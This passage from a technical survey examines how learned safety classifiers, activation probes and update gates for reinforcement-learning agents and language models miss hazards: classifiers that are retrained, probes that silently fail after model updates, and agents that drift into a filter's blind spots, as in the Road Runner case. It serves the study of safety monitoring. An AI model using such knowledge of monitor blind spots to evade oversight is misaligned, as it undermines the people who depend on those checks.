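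Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally failed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with a more complex arm movement, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often stalled the robot.

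The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as the others, and reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. It would also miss a classifier error when the prediction is correct. For example, a world model could perfectly predict that the next screen in Road Runner is one the classifier wrongly labels safe.

### Keeping away from the boundary

Another approach is to change what the agent learns. Companies often pair a language model with a separate classifier that blocks harmful answers. A common way to reduce blocking is to train the model to give answers that the classifier scores lower. Ball and Haupt (2025) point out in *Don't Walk the Line* that this training tends to produce answers that score just below the blocking threshold, where the classifier is least reliable.

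Let t be the probability that an answer is unsafe, u its usefulness, and λ the penalty for blocking a safe answer. Showing an answer is worth u − t on average, and blocking it is worth −λ(1 − t). Suppose u and λ are both 1 and the system blocks answers with t above 0.5. A shown answer is worth 0.95 at t = 0.05 and 0.55 at t = 0.45. A blocked answer is worth −0.45 at t = 0.55 and −0.05 at t = 0.95. The combined system therefore does worst on doubtful answers just above the threshold.

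Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains the language model with a reward of u − t below 0.5 and u + t above it. They applied it to four models and tested them on 1,000 prompts, including harmless requests, harmful requests, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). GPT-4.1 graded the answers that passed the filter, scoring harm from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4.

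| Model | Harm, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Harm fell in every model, and the one drop in helpfulness was not statistically significant. These grades describe the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall in harm came from the filter missing less and how much from the model writing fewer harmful answers.

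Two variations show how sensitive the method is to its reward. Without the usefulness term, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell to 1.40. In the other variation, the reward encouraged blatantly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. Harm rose in three of the four models because the filter still let some of those answers through. The main reward contains some of the same incentive, since it gives an answer that is certain to be unsafe one point more than an equally useful answer that is certain to be safe. The usefulness score and a separate penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour keep the model from acting on this incentive.

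Boundary Guidance assumes that the classifier is more accurate far from its threshold than close to it, and Ball and Haupt acknowledge that this may not be enough where the stakes are very high. If the Road Runner classifier was confident that the fatal corner of the screen was safe, training the agent to avoid states the classifier was unsure about would have given it no incentive to leave that corner.

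## How the error rates move when the classifier is retrained

When Saunders and colleagues corrected the labels behind their Road Runner classifier and retrained it, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. Retraining can also make a classifier miss more hazards, even when it improves accuracy.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) published figures that show this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. Their agent must reach a goal on a small island without stepping into the water, and it sees the island as a 32-by-32-pixel image. As in the Atari experiment, a neural network, here called the blocker, learns to imitate a person who blocks unsafe moves. The researchers trained blockers on 500, 750, 1,000 and 2,000 supervised steps. The agent producing those steps either plans its moves with a learned model of the environment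 (the model-based version) or learns by trial and error alone (the model-free version).

| Supervised steps | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, 500 | 78% | 69.4% | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| Model-based, 750 | 85% | 80% | 92% | 8% | 23% |
| Model-based, 1,000 | 89% | 81% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Model-based, 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
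| Model-free, 500 | 57% | 53% | 98% | 2% | 87% |
| Model-free, 750 | 55% | 52% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Model-free, 1,000 | 78% | 70% | 96% | 4% | 41% |
| Model-free, 2,000 | 86% | 78% | 100% | 0% | 28% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published ones, which imply that about half the test cases were unsafe.

Between 500 and 750 steps, the model-based blocker gained 7 points of accuracy and almost 11 points of precision, while its miss rate rose from 0 to 8%. That is about 10 fewer false alarms and 4 more misses per 100 test cases. The change is an improvement only if a miss does less harm than two or three false alarms. The model-free blocker showed a similar trade-off between 750 and 1,000 steps, when its accuracy rose by 23 points and its miss rate rose from 0 to 4%. It had missed no unsafe moves at 750 steps because it blocked about 92% of the safe ones too.

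Each row comes from a separate training run, and the paper reports neither the size of the test set nor any measure of uncertainty. If the test set contained 25 hazards, a miss rate of 8% would be two misses, which could easily be chance. If it contained 250, the same rate would be 20 misses, too many to attribute to the choice of test cases, although a second training run on 750 steps might still have produced a different blocker. The table therefore can't establish that training on 750 steps is worse than training on 500, but someone choosing between these blockers by accuracy would have picked the one that let hazards through.

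The 1,000-step model-based blocker had perfect recall on the test, but the agent still caused 22 catastrophes while training with it, compared with 100 without a blocker. Prakash and colleagues point out that a blocker can hardly learn to stop every unsafe action, especially in states the agent has never encountered.

### Why a better classifier can miss more

A classifier trained on little data may flag any state that looks remotely like a hazard. Retraining it with new safe examples corrects it where it is too strict, which moves the boundary closer to the known hazards. But the gap between those hazards and the nearest known safe state contains no data, so the boundary can end up anywhere in it.

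The car travelling towards a curb at 80 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop. Suppose the training data contain an unsafe example at 20 metres and a safe one at 60, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 40 metres. It then raises false alarms between 31 and 40 metres but has no false negatives. Retraining it with an additional, correctly labelled safe example at 38 metres moves the boundary to 29 metres. The classifier is now wrong over 2 metres instead of 9, so its accuracy has improved, but all its remaining errors are false negatives, because it classifies the unsafe states between 29 and 31 metres as safe.

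The mix of new data can have the same effect. As an agent learns to avoid danger, its recordings contain fewer hazards, and a classifier that outputs probabilities learns to give states lower probabilities of being unsafe. Suppose the unsafe share of the training data falls from 50% to 10%, while the states within each class stay the same. The odds that any given state is unsafe then fall by a factor of nine, so a state that used to score 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) now scores 0.31 (odds of 4 to 9). At a threshold of 0.5, the old version flagged this state and the new version passes it. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would restore the old boundary exactly.

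### Newly missed hazards

Even retraining on the same data changes which cases a network gets wrong, because training starts from random values and processes the examples in random order. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured how common negative flips are when the same network is trained twice on the same data to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Both versions had an error rate of about 30%, but 6.44% of the test images were negative flips.

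Retraining on more data can lower the overall error rate while introducing new errors. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%. The new model corrected the old model's errors on almost 9% of the images but made new errors, called negative flips, on 4%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also reports a high rate of negative flips when a model is fine-tuned on the old data plus new data. A boundary with only two classes will have different rates, but nothing in its training prevents negative flips either.

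These papers divide the number of negative flips by all test cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studies language models, divides by the cases that the old version got right. That is the better choice for a safety boundary, with the count restricted to hazards:

newly missed share = hazards the old version caught and the new one misses / hazards the old version caught

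The overall miss rate can hide this number completely. Suppose a tester runs two versions of a warehouse robot's boundary on the same 1,000 hazards:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 965 | 15 |
| Old version misses | 15 | 5 |

Both versions miss 20 of the 1,000 hazards, so the miss rate stays at 2%. But the new version misses 15 of the 980 hazards that the old one caught, or 1.5%. Suppose all 20 of the old misses involved a glass door, and the staff have since put a rail in front of it. If the 15 new misses are at the top of a staircase, the robot can now fall down the stairs, because nobody installed a rail where the boundary had always stopped it.

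One precaution is to run both versions for a while and stop the robot when either one raises an alarm. In the example, the pair misses only the 5 hazards that both versions miss, but its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two versions' rates. The pair never lets the agent enter a state that the old version blocks, so it is useful during a transition but defeats the purpose of retraining if it becomes permanent.

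A tester has to run both versions of the classifier on every hazard, not just those close to the threshold. Yan and colleagues found that the images that flipped tended to be ones the networks were uncertain about, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from the rest. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that confident predictions can flip too, for example when a model relies on a coincidental feature of the training images.

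Designers can also train against flips. Yan and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises the new version for departing from the old version's outputs:

penalty = [α + β · 1(old version was right)] · distance(new output, old output)

The bracket equals α where the old version was wrong and α + β where it was right, so training puts more weight on matching the old version's correct answers. With α at 1 and β at 5, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of the images, and the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Raising β to 20 gave worse results than using no penalty, with 6.94% flips and an error rate of 33.55%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version cut flips to 1.70% but took about 16 times as much computation. None of these methods eliminated negative flips, so updates still need to be tested, although the test will reject fewer of them.

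### When the model underneath changes

A boundary can also move even if nobody retrains the classifier. Many classifiers take their input from another network, as the maze filter did when it used the planner's description of the scene. If a designer updates that network, the classifier receives different numbers for the same state and may classify it differently.

The tests of this effect use language models, where a small classifier called a probe takes the model's internal activations as input and flags harmful text. Most of the tests measure the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

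In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. Noise of magnitude 0.02 cut the AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Someone monitoring only the confidence could easily have missed the failure.

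This noise rotates the embedding by roughly 31° under the paper's formula for random noise, which adds an independent error to each of 896 coordinates. With an embedding of length 1 and errors of 0.02, the total error is about 0.6. The paper describes the rotation as about 1°, which would make the result alarming. It also lists the size of the drift in real updates as unknown.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested actual changes to two language models, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, whichever type was used. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43–54% of cases. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the model still represented the distinction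 between safe and unsafe, but in a way the old probe couldn't detect. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning.

An AUC that stays high is still no guarantee. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then left probe and threshold alone while they replaced the model with its next public version. In 18 comparisons, the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. The two largest shifts were:

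| Update of Mistral-7B | AUC | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-following model | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.01% → 15.12% | 60% → 21% |
| Instruction-following model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | fell by about 95% | 26% → 64% |

The AUC depends only on how the cases rank against each other. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but hazards fall below the threshold. In the second row, the probe missed more than twice as many harmful prompts as before. It also raised fewer false alarms, which is the change its users would have noticed most, and they might well have taken it for an improvement.

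Shire and Kim could restore the false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which needs no new labels, but this doesn't cap the miss rate. After the update in the first row, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before it. If misses must stay rare, the designer needs to recalibrate on unsafe examples with the conformal method described earlier. Duan repaired every damaged probe in a targeted test by mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones. In Shire and Kim's tests, this kind of mapping kept the AUC high but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target, so it doesn't remove the need to recalibrate.

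### Validity and coverage during training

On the island, more training data mostly made the blocker less strict. Training can also move a boundary the other way. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, trained barrier functions for Cart-Pole and tracked their coverage and validity as training went on. Validity is the share of all states that meet both of these conditions:

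- If the state is already a failure, the barrier doesn't call it safe.
- If the barrier calls the state safe, some action leads to a next state whose score is at least 90% of the current one, so the agent can stay in the safe region.

As validity rose during training, coverage tended to fall. Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions, because a state that the barrier calls unsafe can't violate either condition. A barrier that calls every state unsafe therefore has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0. It is more informative to divide (1 − validity) by coverage, which gives the share of states called safe that violate a condition. The table shows this share, calculated from the paper's averages over five training runs.

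| Barrier | Validity | Coverage | Violations among states called safe | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.476 | 0.767 | 68% | 493 |
| Plain network, also trained on known failure states | 0.603 | 0.595 | 67% | 465 |
| Network with output limited to possible values | 0.752 | 0.477 | 52% | 500 |

Training on known failures raised validity by almost 13 points, but the share of violations among the states called safe hardly changed. Nearly all the gain came from calling fewer states safe. Limiting the network's output also shrank the region called safe, but it brought a real improvement as well. The plain network and the one with limited output earned almost the same reward, and Tan and colleagues stress that the usual reinforcement learning measures don't reveal such differences between barriers.

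### Opening new territory with evidence

Designers often retrain the classifier to let the agent enter more states. They then need evidence about the states that the new boundary reclassifies as safe.

In *Learning to Nudge*, Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) trained a barrier that lets a simulated robot arm push bottles aside as long as none tilts by more than 15°. Their first training data came from a crude policy that stepped back whenever a bottle was close to the limit. The resulting boundary was so strict that the arm froze in crowded scenes. They then selected recorded states near the boundary, restored them in the simulator and, for up to four steps, took the action the barrier rated safest. They relabelled each state according to the outcome and retrained the barrier on the corrected data.

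After 47 rounds, the boundary had moved outwards and the arm reached its goal more reliably. No run broke the limit with 4 or 10 bottles on the table, but some did with 20 and 40, and those runs reached an average maximum tilt of 17.65° and 18.88° respectively. A version trained with half the safety margin was less safe. The four-step simulations may also have missed some errors, since they can't detect a bottle that tips after the fourth step.

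*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), builds this kind of expansion into training. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, and then repeats four steps:

1. Train a group of networks to predict what the environment will do next. Where their combined prediction is too uncertain, the algorithm treats the state and action as off limits.
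2. Train a new safety filter inside this learned model, penalising it for failures and for entering uncertain regions.
3. Evaluate the filter in the learned model, and train it again if it doesn't pass.
4. Let the agent learn in the real environment behind the filter, and add what it records to the data.

With more data, the predictions improve, the uncertain region shrinks, and the next filter can permit a larger region. On a version of Cart-Pole in which the cart must reach a goal far from the initial data, the permitted region grew until it included the goal, with at most one failure during training. On a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables, the region grew much less. Failures in both tasks were at least a hundred times rarer than with the competing methods.

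Dyna-SAuR trains every filter from scratch, so a new one could miss hazards that its predecessor caught. The evaluation in step 3 is meant to stop a bad filter before the agent relies on it, but it uses the same learned model as the training. If the model confidently predicts that a dangerous action is harmless, the filter learns to allow that action and the evaluation doesn't detect the mistake. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, a group of networks agreed on a wrong prediction. A designer can catch errors that this evaluation misses by using an independent simulator or a set of hazards labelled by other means.

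### A test for accepting an update

A designer can treat each retrained version as a candidate, and keep the old one in service until the candidate has passed the following steps:

1. **Recalibrate.** Set the candidate's threshold for the required miss rate, using unsafe examples that appear in neither the training data nor the test sets.
2. **Run both versions on a frozen set of hazards.** Nobody may train on this set, and it stays the same from one update to the next.
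3. **Run both versions on fresh hazards from the current policy.** The frozen set goes out of date as the agent learns.
4. **Count the newly missed hazards in both sets.** If there are any, the candidate fails.
5. **Compare false alarms, coverage and accuracy.** These decide whether a candidate with no newly missed hazards is worth adopting.

The order matters because no gain in step 5 can make up for a loss in step 4. This rule would have rejected the 750-step version of the model-based blocker, which did not catch every hazard in the test as the 500-step version had. It would have accepted the 1,000-step version, which also caught every hazard and roughly halved the false alarms. Following the rule would have required 250 more steps of human supervision.

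The agent produced the fresh hazards in step 3 behind the old filter, so they provide little information about states the old filter kept it from reaching. A tester can sample those states directly, because any newly missed hazard must be a state that the old version flagged and the new one passes. Suppose these newly passed states make up 2% of the state space. If the tester draws 300 of them at random, simulates each one and finds none unsafe, the rule of three limits the unsafe share among them to about 1%, so newly missed hazards make up at most about 0.02% of the whole state space. Sampling at random from the whole space would take about 15,000 draws to get an equally tight limit.

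One objection to step 4 is that it's too strict. Even retraining on identical data causes flips, so with a large frozen set the rule will reject many candidates that are better overall, including one that fixes 50 misses and adds one. A designer can soften the rule by sorting hazards by the damage they do and applying it only to those with irreversible consequences. Before rejecting a candidate over a newly missed hazard, the designer should also check the reference label, which may be wrong. If the label is right, the designer can lower the candidate's threshold until it catches the hazard, then check how much coverage is left.

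Passing is limited evidence too. If the old version caught 980 hazards and the candidate misses none of them, the true newly missed share could still be 0.3%. A candidate with that share has about a 5% chance of passing, but if the designer tests 20 independent candidates of this quality, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. A designer who keeps retraining until something passes should therefore record how many candidates failed, and keep a second frozen set for testing the one that is about to go into service. Every accepted update also adds a small risk, and determining whether the total can stay bounded over an unlimited series of updates is harder than testing any one of them.

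## Whether total risk can stay bounded over many updates

Each update to a learning agent can itself be classified as safe or unsafe. A gate makes this decision, and either accepts a proposed change to the agent's parameters (the numbers that make up its network) or rejects it and keeps the old version. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether such a gate can run indefinitely while the total risk stays bounded.

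Two rates describe the gate at the n-th proposal. The first, δₙ, is the share of unsafe changes it would accept, which is its miss rate. The second, TPRₙ, is the share of safe changes it would accept, which is one minus its false-alarm rate. (Scrivens counts "safe" as positive, hence "true positive rate".) The paper sets two conditions:

- The sum of all δₙ is finite, so the total risk is bounded.
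- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so the agent never stops improving.

The first sum is finite only if the miss rate falls fast enough. The table covers the case where every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent.

| Miss rate at proposal n | Sum over 1,000 proposals | Sum over all proposals | Chance of never accepting an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | infinite | 0 |
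| 0.01/n | 0.075 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.01/n² | 0.016 | 0.016 | 98.4% |

The sum of the middle row looks harmless for a long time but grows without limit, so an unsafe change eventually gets through. Only the last row meets the first condition.

The second condition rules out a gate that meets the first by rejecting nearly everything. A gate that accepts 10% of safe changes at every step meets the second condition. If the acceptance rate instead falls as 1/n², where n is the step number, the rates over all steps sum to about 1.64, so the gate accepts fewer than two safe changes on average, however long it runs.

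### Why a stricter gate runs out of safe changes

Scrivens proves that a classifier can't meet both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any change that looks safe could also have been unsafe. The proof has four steps:

1. Call the set of changes that the gate accepts A. Then δ is the probability that an unsafe change falls in A, and TPR is the probability that a safe one does.
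2. For each possible change, take the ratio of how common it is among safe changes to how common it is among unsafe ones. Adding up this ratio over A, weighted by how common each change is among unsafe ones, gives TPR.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, turns this into a limit, TPR ≤ C · δ^β. C is larger the more the two distributions differ, and β is below 1.
4. If δₙ is at most c/n^p with p above 1, then TPRₙ is at most C · c^β / n^(pβ). With a suitable choice of β, pβ is also above 1, so the sum of the TPRₙ is finite.

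Suppose the gate gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. Then β = 2/3 and C = 2.72 is one valid choice.

| Miss rate δ | Highest possible TPR | Limit from step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.59% |

With a miss rate of 0.01/n², TPRₙ is at most 0.126/n^(4/3). These bounds sum to 0.45 over all n, so the gate would probably never accept a safe change.

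The theorem applies only to miss rates that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p > 1. A miss rate proportional to 1/(n · (ln n)²) falls more slowly but still has a finite sum. With the same two bell curves, the best gate with this miss rate meets both conditions, so the impossibility doesn't hold for every miss rate with a finite sum.

This exception helps little in practice, because finite runs are limited almost as severely. Over N proposals with a total miss budget B, the number of safe changes a classifier can accept is at most N times the best TPR at a miss rate of B/N. With B = 1 and the same bell curves, the maximum is about 9 safe changes in 100 proposals, but only 87 in a million.

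### Eighteen classifiers that all fail

The main experiment used a simulated robot that has to cross a plane without hitting three obstacles. Its controller has 240 parameters, and each proposal adds a little random noise to all of them. About 19% of these changes leave the controller safe. Scrivens first tested three gates over 500 proposals:

| Gate | Unsafe changes accepted (δ) | Safe changes accepted (TPR) |
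|---|---|---|
| Network trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Same network, retrained every 50 proposals | 2% | 1% |
| Barrier function with an adaptive boundary | 9% | 5% |

The retrained gate rejected every proposal after proposal 42. Its first retraining was scheduled for later, so retraining can't have caused the rejections if the schedule is as described.

Fifteen more classifiers, from logistic regression to a deep network, brought the total to eighteen. Two of the deep networks classified all 1,000 of their training examples correctly, but on new proposals one had a summed δ of 52 and a summed TPR of 66, and the other had 57 and 70. Both had memorized the training examples and learned little that applied to new proposals.

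All eighteen failed the two conditions, but this is weak support for the theorem because any gate with a fixed threshold and a constant miss rate above zero fails the first condition, however good it is. Scrivens also tested artificial data with the bell curves two standard deviations apart. The best classifier there accepted 86.4% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed for the same reason. By the formula for finite runs, a stricter threshold could have accepted 95 of 500 safe changes with a miss budget of 1.

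The gates on the robot were also barely better than guessing, and two of the three in the table accepted unsafe changes at a higher rate than safe ones. Their inputs were the controller's parameters or summaries of them, which reveal little about how it will behave. On three standard simulated robots, the measured separation between safe and unsafe changes was only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations.

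Gates that observe behaviour did better. Scrivens adapted three methods from safe reinforcement learning and ran each on 200 proposals, first with short simulations and then with full access to the true safety test. The table gives the summed δ and the summed TPR.

| Gate | Short simulations, δ / TPR | Full access, δ / TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | 17 / 49 | 0 / 37 |
| Lyapunov method | 34 / 108 | 52 / 37 |
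| Safety shield | 54 / 146 | 0 / 78 |

Two of the gates made no errors with full access because they effectively ran the true test on every proposal. The theorem doesn't apply to them, since that test completely separates safe from unsafe changes. The drawback is that each check took about 410 milliseconds in the main experiment.

### When unsafe proposals become rarer

The harm depends on how many unsafe changes get through, but the first condition adds up only the miss rates δₙ. If qₙ is the probability that proposal n is unsafe, the expected number of unsafe changes that get through is the sum of qₙ · δₙ.

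Suppose a gate always accepts 20% of unsafe changes and 80% of safe ones, and qₙ, the probability that the nth proposed change is unsafe, falls as 0.1/n². The gate fails the first condition because the sum of its miss rates is infinite. But the expected number of unsafe changes it ever accepts is only about 0.033, and it still accepts most safe ones.

A slower decline in qₙ is also enough. If qₙ is 0.1/n, a gate that accepts the nth proposal with probability 1/√n, without examining it, lets through 0.26 unsafe changes on average, while the expected number of safe changes it accepts is still infinite. The theorem remains true in both cases, but it no longer limits the actual risk. If qₙ never drops below some fixed level, such as 1%, the theorem applies in full.

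A designer can't rely on an agent's proposals becoming safer as it learns, though they might well do so. The proposals in Scrivens's main experiment were random, so learning could not make them safer. In a real system, training favours changes that raise the reward, which can lead the agent to the cases a classifier misses, as happened with the Road Runner agent. When this happens, δₙ rises while qₙ falls. Scrivens lists the lack of any analysis of adversarial changes as a limitation.

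The decline would also be hard to confirm. At proposal 1,000 in the first example, qₙ is one in ten million. By the rule of three, confirming a value that low would take about 30 million proposals with no unsafe ones.

### Collecting new evidence for every update

The theorem also assumes a fixed overlap between safe and unsafe changes. A gate can reduce this overlap by testing each candidate on more cases than the previous one.

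Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate of this kind. It compares each candidate with the current version on new test cases and accepts the candidate only if the evidence for an improvement is strong enough. The k-th test may wrongly accept a candidate with probability at most

α_k = α / (k(k + 1))

These limits add up to α, so with α = 0.05 the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

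The tests get stricter, but the number of cases they need grows only with the logarithm of 1/α_k. If a candidate is truly 5 percentage points better, the paper's formula gives the number of cases that is enough to accept it with 90% probability:

| Test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | about 9,500 |
| 1,000th | about 25,000 |
| 1,000,000th | about 40,000 |

The gate can therefore keep accepting 90% of such improvements for ever while its total error stays bounded.

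In one of the paper's simulations, a gate without this extra testing adopted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks. Over 40 proposals, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The same problem arises with medical software that keeps learning, where regulators call a gradual decline over successive approvals "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly in simulations when the approval policy had no limit on its error rate.

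For a safety boundary, the score could be the share of hazards it catches. The number of cases needed is proportional to the inverse square of the improvement being confirmed, so confirming a gain of 0.1 percentage points instead of 5 takes 2,500 times as many, or about 24 million hazards for the first test. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the chosen score, so an updated boundary could still miss hazards that the previous one caught.

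The guarantee that the score never falls also requires the test cases to keep coming from the same source. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) raises this objection to earlier approval methods for medical software, and the objection is stronger for an agent whose updates change which hazards it meets. Wu and colleagues' demonstration on a real learning system, an image classifier, consisted of two tests, one ending in acceptance and one in rejection. It shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not how often it errs over a long series of tests.

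### Accepting only small changes

Scrivens proposes a gate that doesn't try to recognize unsafe changes. It starts from a controller that has passed the safety test with some room to spare and accepts only changes too small to use up that room. Two numbers set the limit:

- The margin m is the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle in the test runs.
- The Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how far the robot's path can move per unit of change in the parameters.

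A change of size s moves the path by at most L · s. If s is less than m/L, the path moves by less than m and can't reach an obstacle. The gate therefore accepts every change inside a ball of radius r = m/L and rejects the rest. Each check takes about 0.01 milliseconds.

For the 240-parameter controller, m was 0.326 and L was estimated at 44.57, so the radius r was 0.0073. The classifiers had failed on changes typically about 0.155 in size, 21 times the radius. At that size, the ball accepts fewer than one change in a million.

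Scrivens therefore tested the ball with noise 30 times smaller. It accepted all 500 proposals, and all were safe. Because there were no unsafe proposals, the run didn't test whether the ball would reject them, and a gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well. The result also isn't directly comparable with those of the classifiers, which were tested on much larger changes, most of them unsafe.

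The radius also depends on how L was obtained. Scrivens tested controllers with up to 17,408 parameters and calculated both an estimated and a provable L for each. For the largest controller, the estimated L gave a radius of 0.024 and the provable L gave about 0.00003, almost 800 times smaller. Staying within the provable radius means changing each parameter by about 0.0000002 on average. The paper's claim of zero misses without further assumptions holds only for this smaller radius.

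### Moving the centre

An agent confined to one ball soon stops improving. In one experiment, the controller had used 95% of the radius after improving performance by about 3%. To allow further improvement, Scrivens moves the centre to the best controller found in the ball, provided it passes the safety test, and the gate calculates a new margin, Lipschitz constant and radius. The guarantee then depends on repeating the safety test at every centre, and it covers only the situations tested, such as 50 or 100 fixed pairs of start and target positions.

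Whether the resulting improvement is unbounded, as Scrivens describes it, depends on the task. With a simulated robot arm and no obstacles, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61 over ten centres, and the room for further changes grew with it. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the arm's reward hardly improved after the fifth centre. The best controllers passed close to the obstacles, so each improvement left less room for further changes.

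In one of the five runs with obstacles, the gate also accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. The estimate of L included a safety factor of 2.5, which evidently wasn't enough in that run.

Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of further training. The safety test was a set of ten adversarial prompts. The gate accepted 158 steps without a test because they stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 triggered a test, and the model passed each time.

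When the test used 50 prompts, the ball accepted 151 steps and the model failed 20 of the 49 tests. The final model scored 0.98, which counted as unsafe. Scrivens maintains that the guarantee of zero misses doesn't depend on which test is used. But unless the model was unsafe from the start, either the ball accepted an unsafe change or training continued from a version that had failed its test.

A more basic difficulty is that a model either passes or fails each prompt, so its score can jump after an arbitrarily small change and has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Scrivens acknowledges that L is only an estimate for the language model and that the guarantee depends on it.

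There appears to be little outside discussion of the paper. In *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, Floyd cites the abstract, accepts the paper's conclusion, and defines a verifier as something that produces evidence others can check. The ball with a provable L qualifies by that standard, but the version for language models produces no such evidence.

### A certified box around a safe policy

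A gate can also get its limit from the network's outputs. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, start with a policy that is safe on one task and train it on a second without letting it become unsafe on the first. Their method has three steps:

1. List every state of the first task in which at least one action is unsafe, together with its safe actions.
2. Find a box around the policy's parameters, as large as possible, in which every policy prefers a safe action in all of these states.
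3. Train on the second task, and after each update move any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

To certify the box, the method calculates the lowest total probability that any policy in it could give to the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a minimum above M/(M + 1) is enough. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe.

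The box never moves, so the guarantee for the first task holds after any number of updates. No risk accumulates, but the agent can learn only what fits in the box. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier avoided a limit on distance by pairing each update to the environment model and control program with a matching change to the formal safety proof.

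Anisimov and colleagues tested their method, SafeAdapt, on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The holes are in different places in the first and second tasks. After ordinary training on the second task, the policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the listed states of the first task, but only 10% of its runs there were safe. With SafeAdapt, both figures were 100%, and the agent solved the second task every time. On a larger 8-by-8 grid, the SafeAdapt agent solved the second task in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for ordinary training.

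On another grid, the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones. After ordinary training, the policy chose an unsafe action in 7% of the listed states. All of its runs on the first task were still safe because it never reached those states, so a test that counted only accidents would have missed these unsafe choices.

The guarantee holds only if the task has a finite number of states and the agent always takes its most probable action. It covers only the first task, so the agent may still fall into holes in the second. Most importantly, someone has to supply a complete and correct list of unsafe actions. Anisimov and colleagues expect engineers to write this list as a rule, such as never moving towards an adjacent hole. If a learned classifier supplied the list instead, any unsafe action it missed would count as safe in the certificate.

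## Comparing a learned boundary with one specified by people

A boundary that people specify, such as the hand-written list of unsafe actions behind SafeAdapt's certificate, can also have misses and false alarms. A tester can count them the same way as for a learned boundary.

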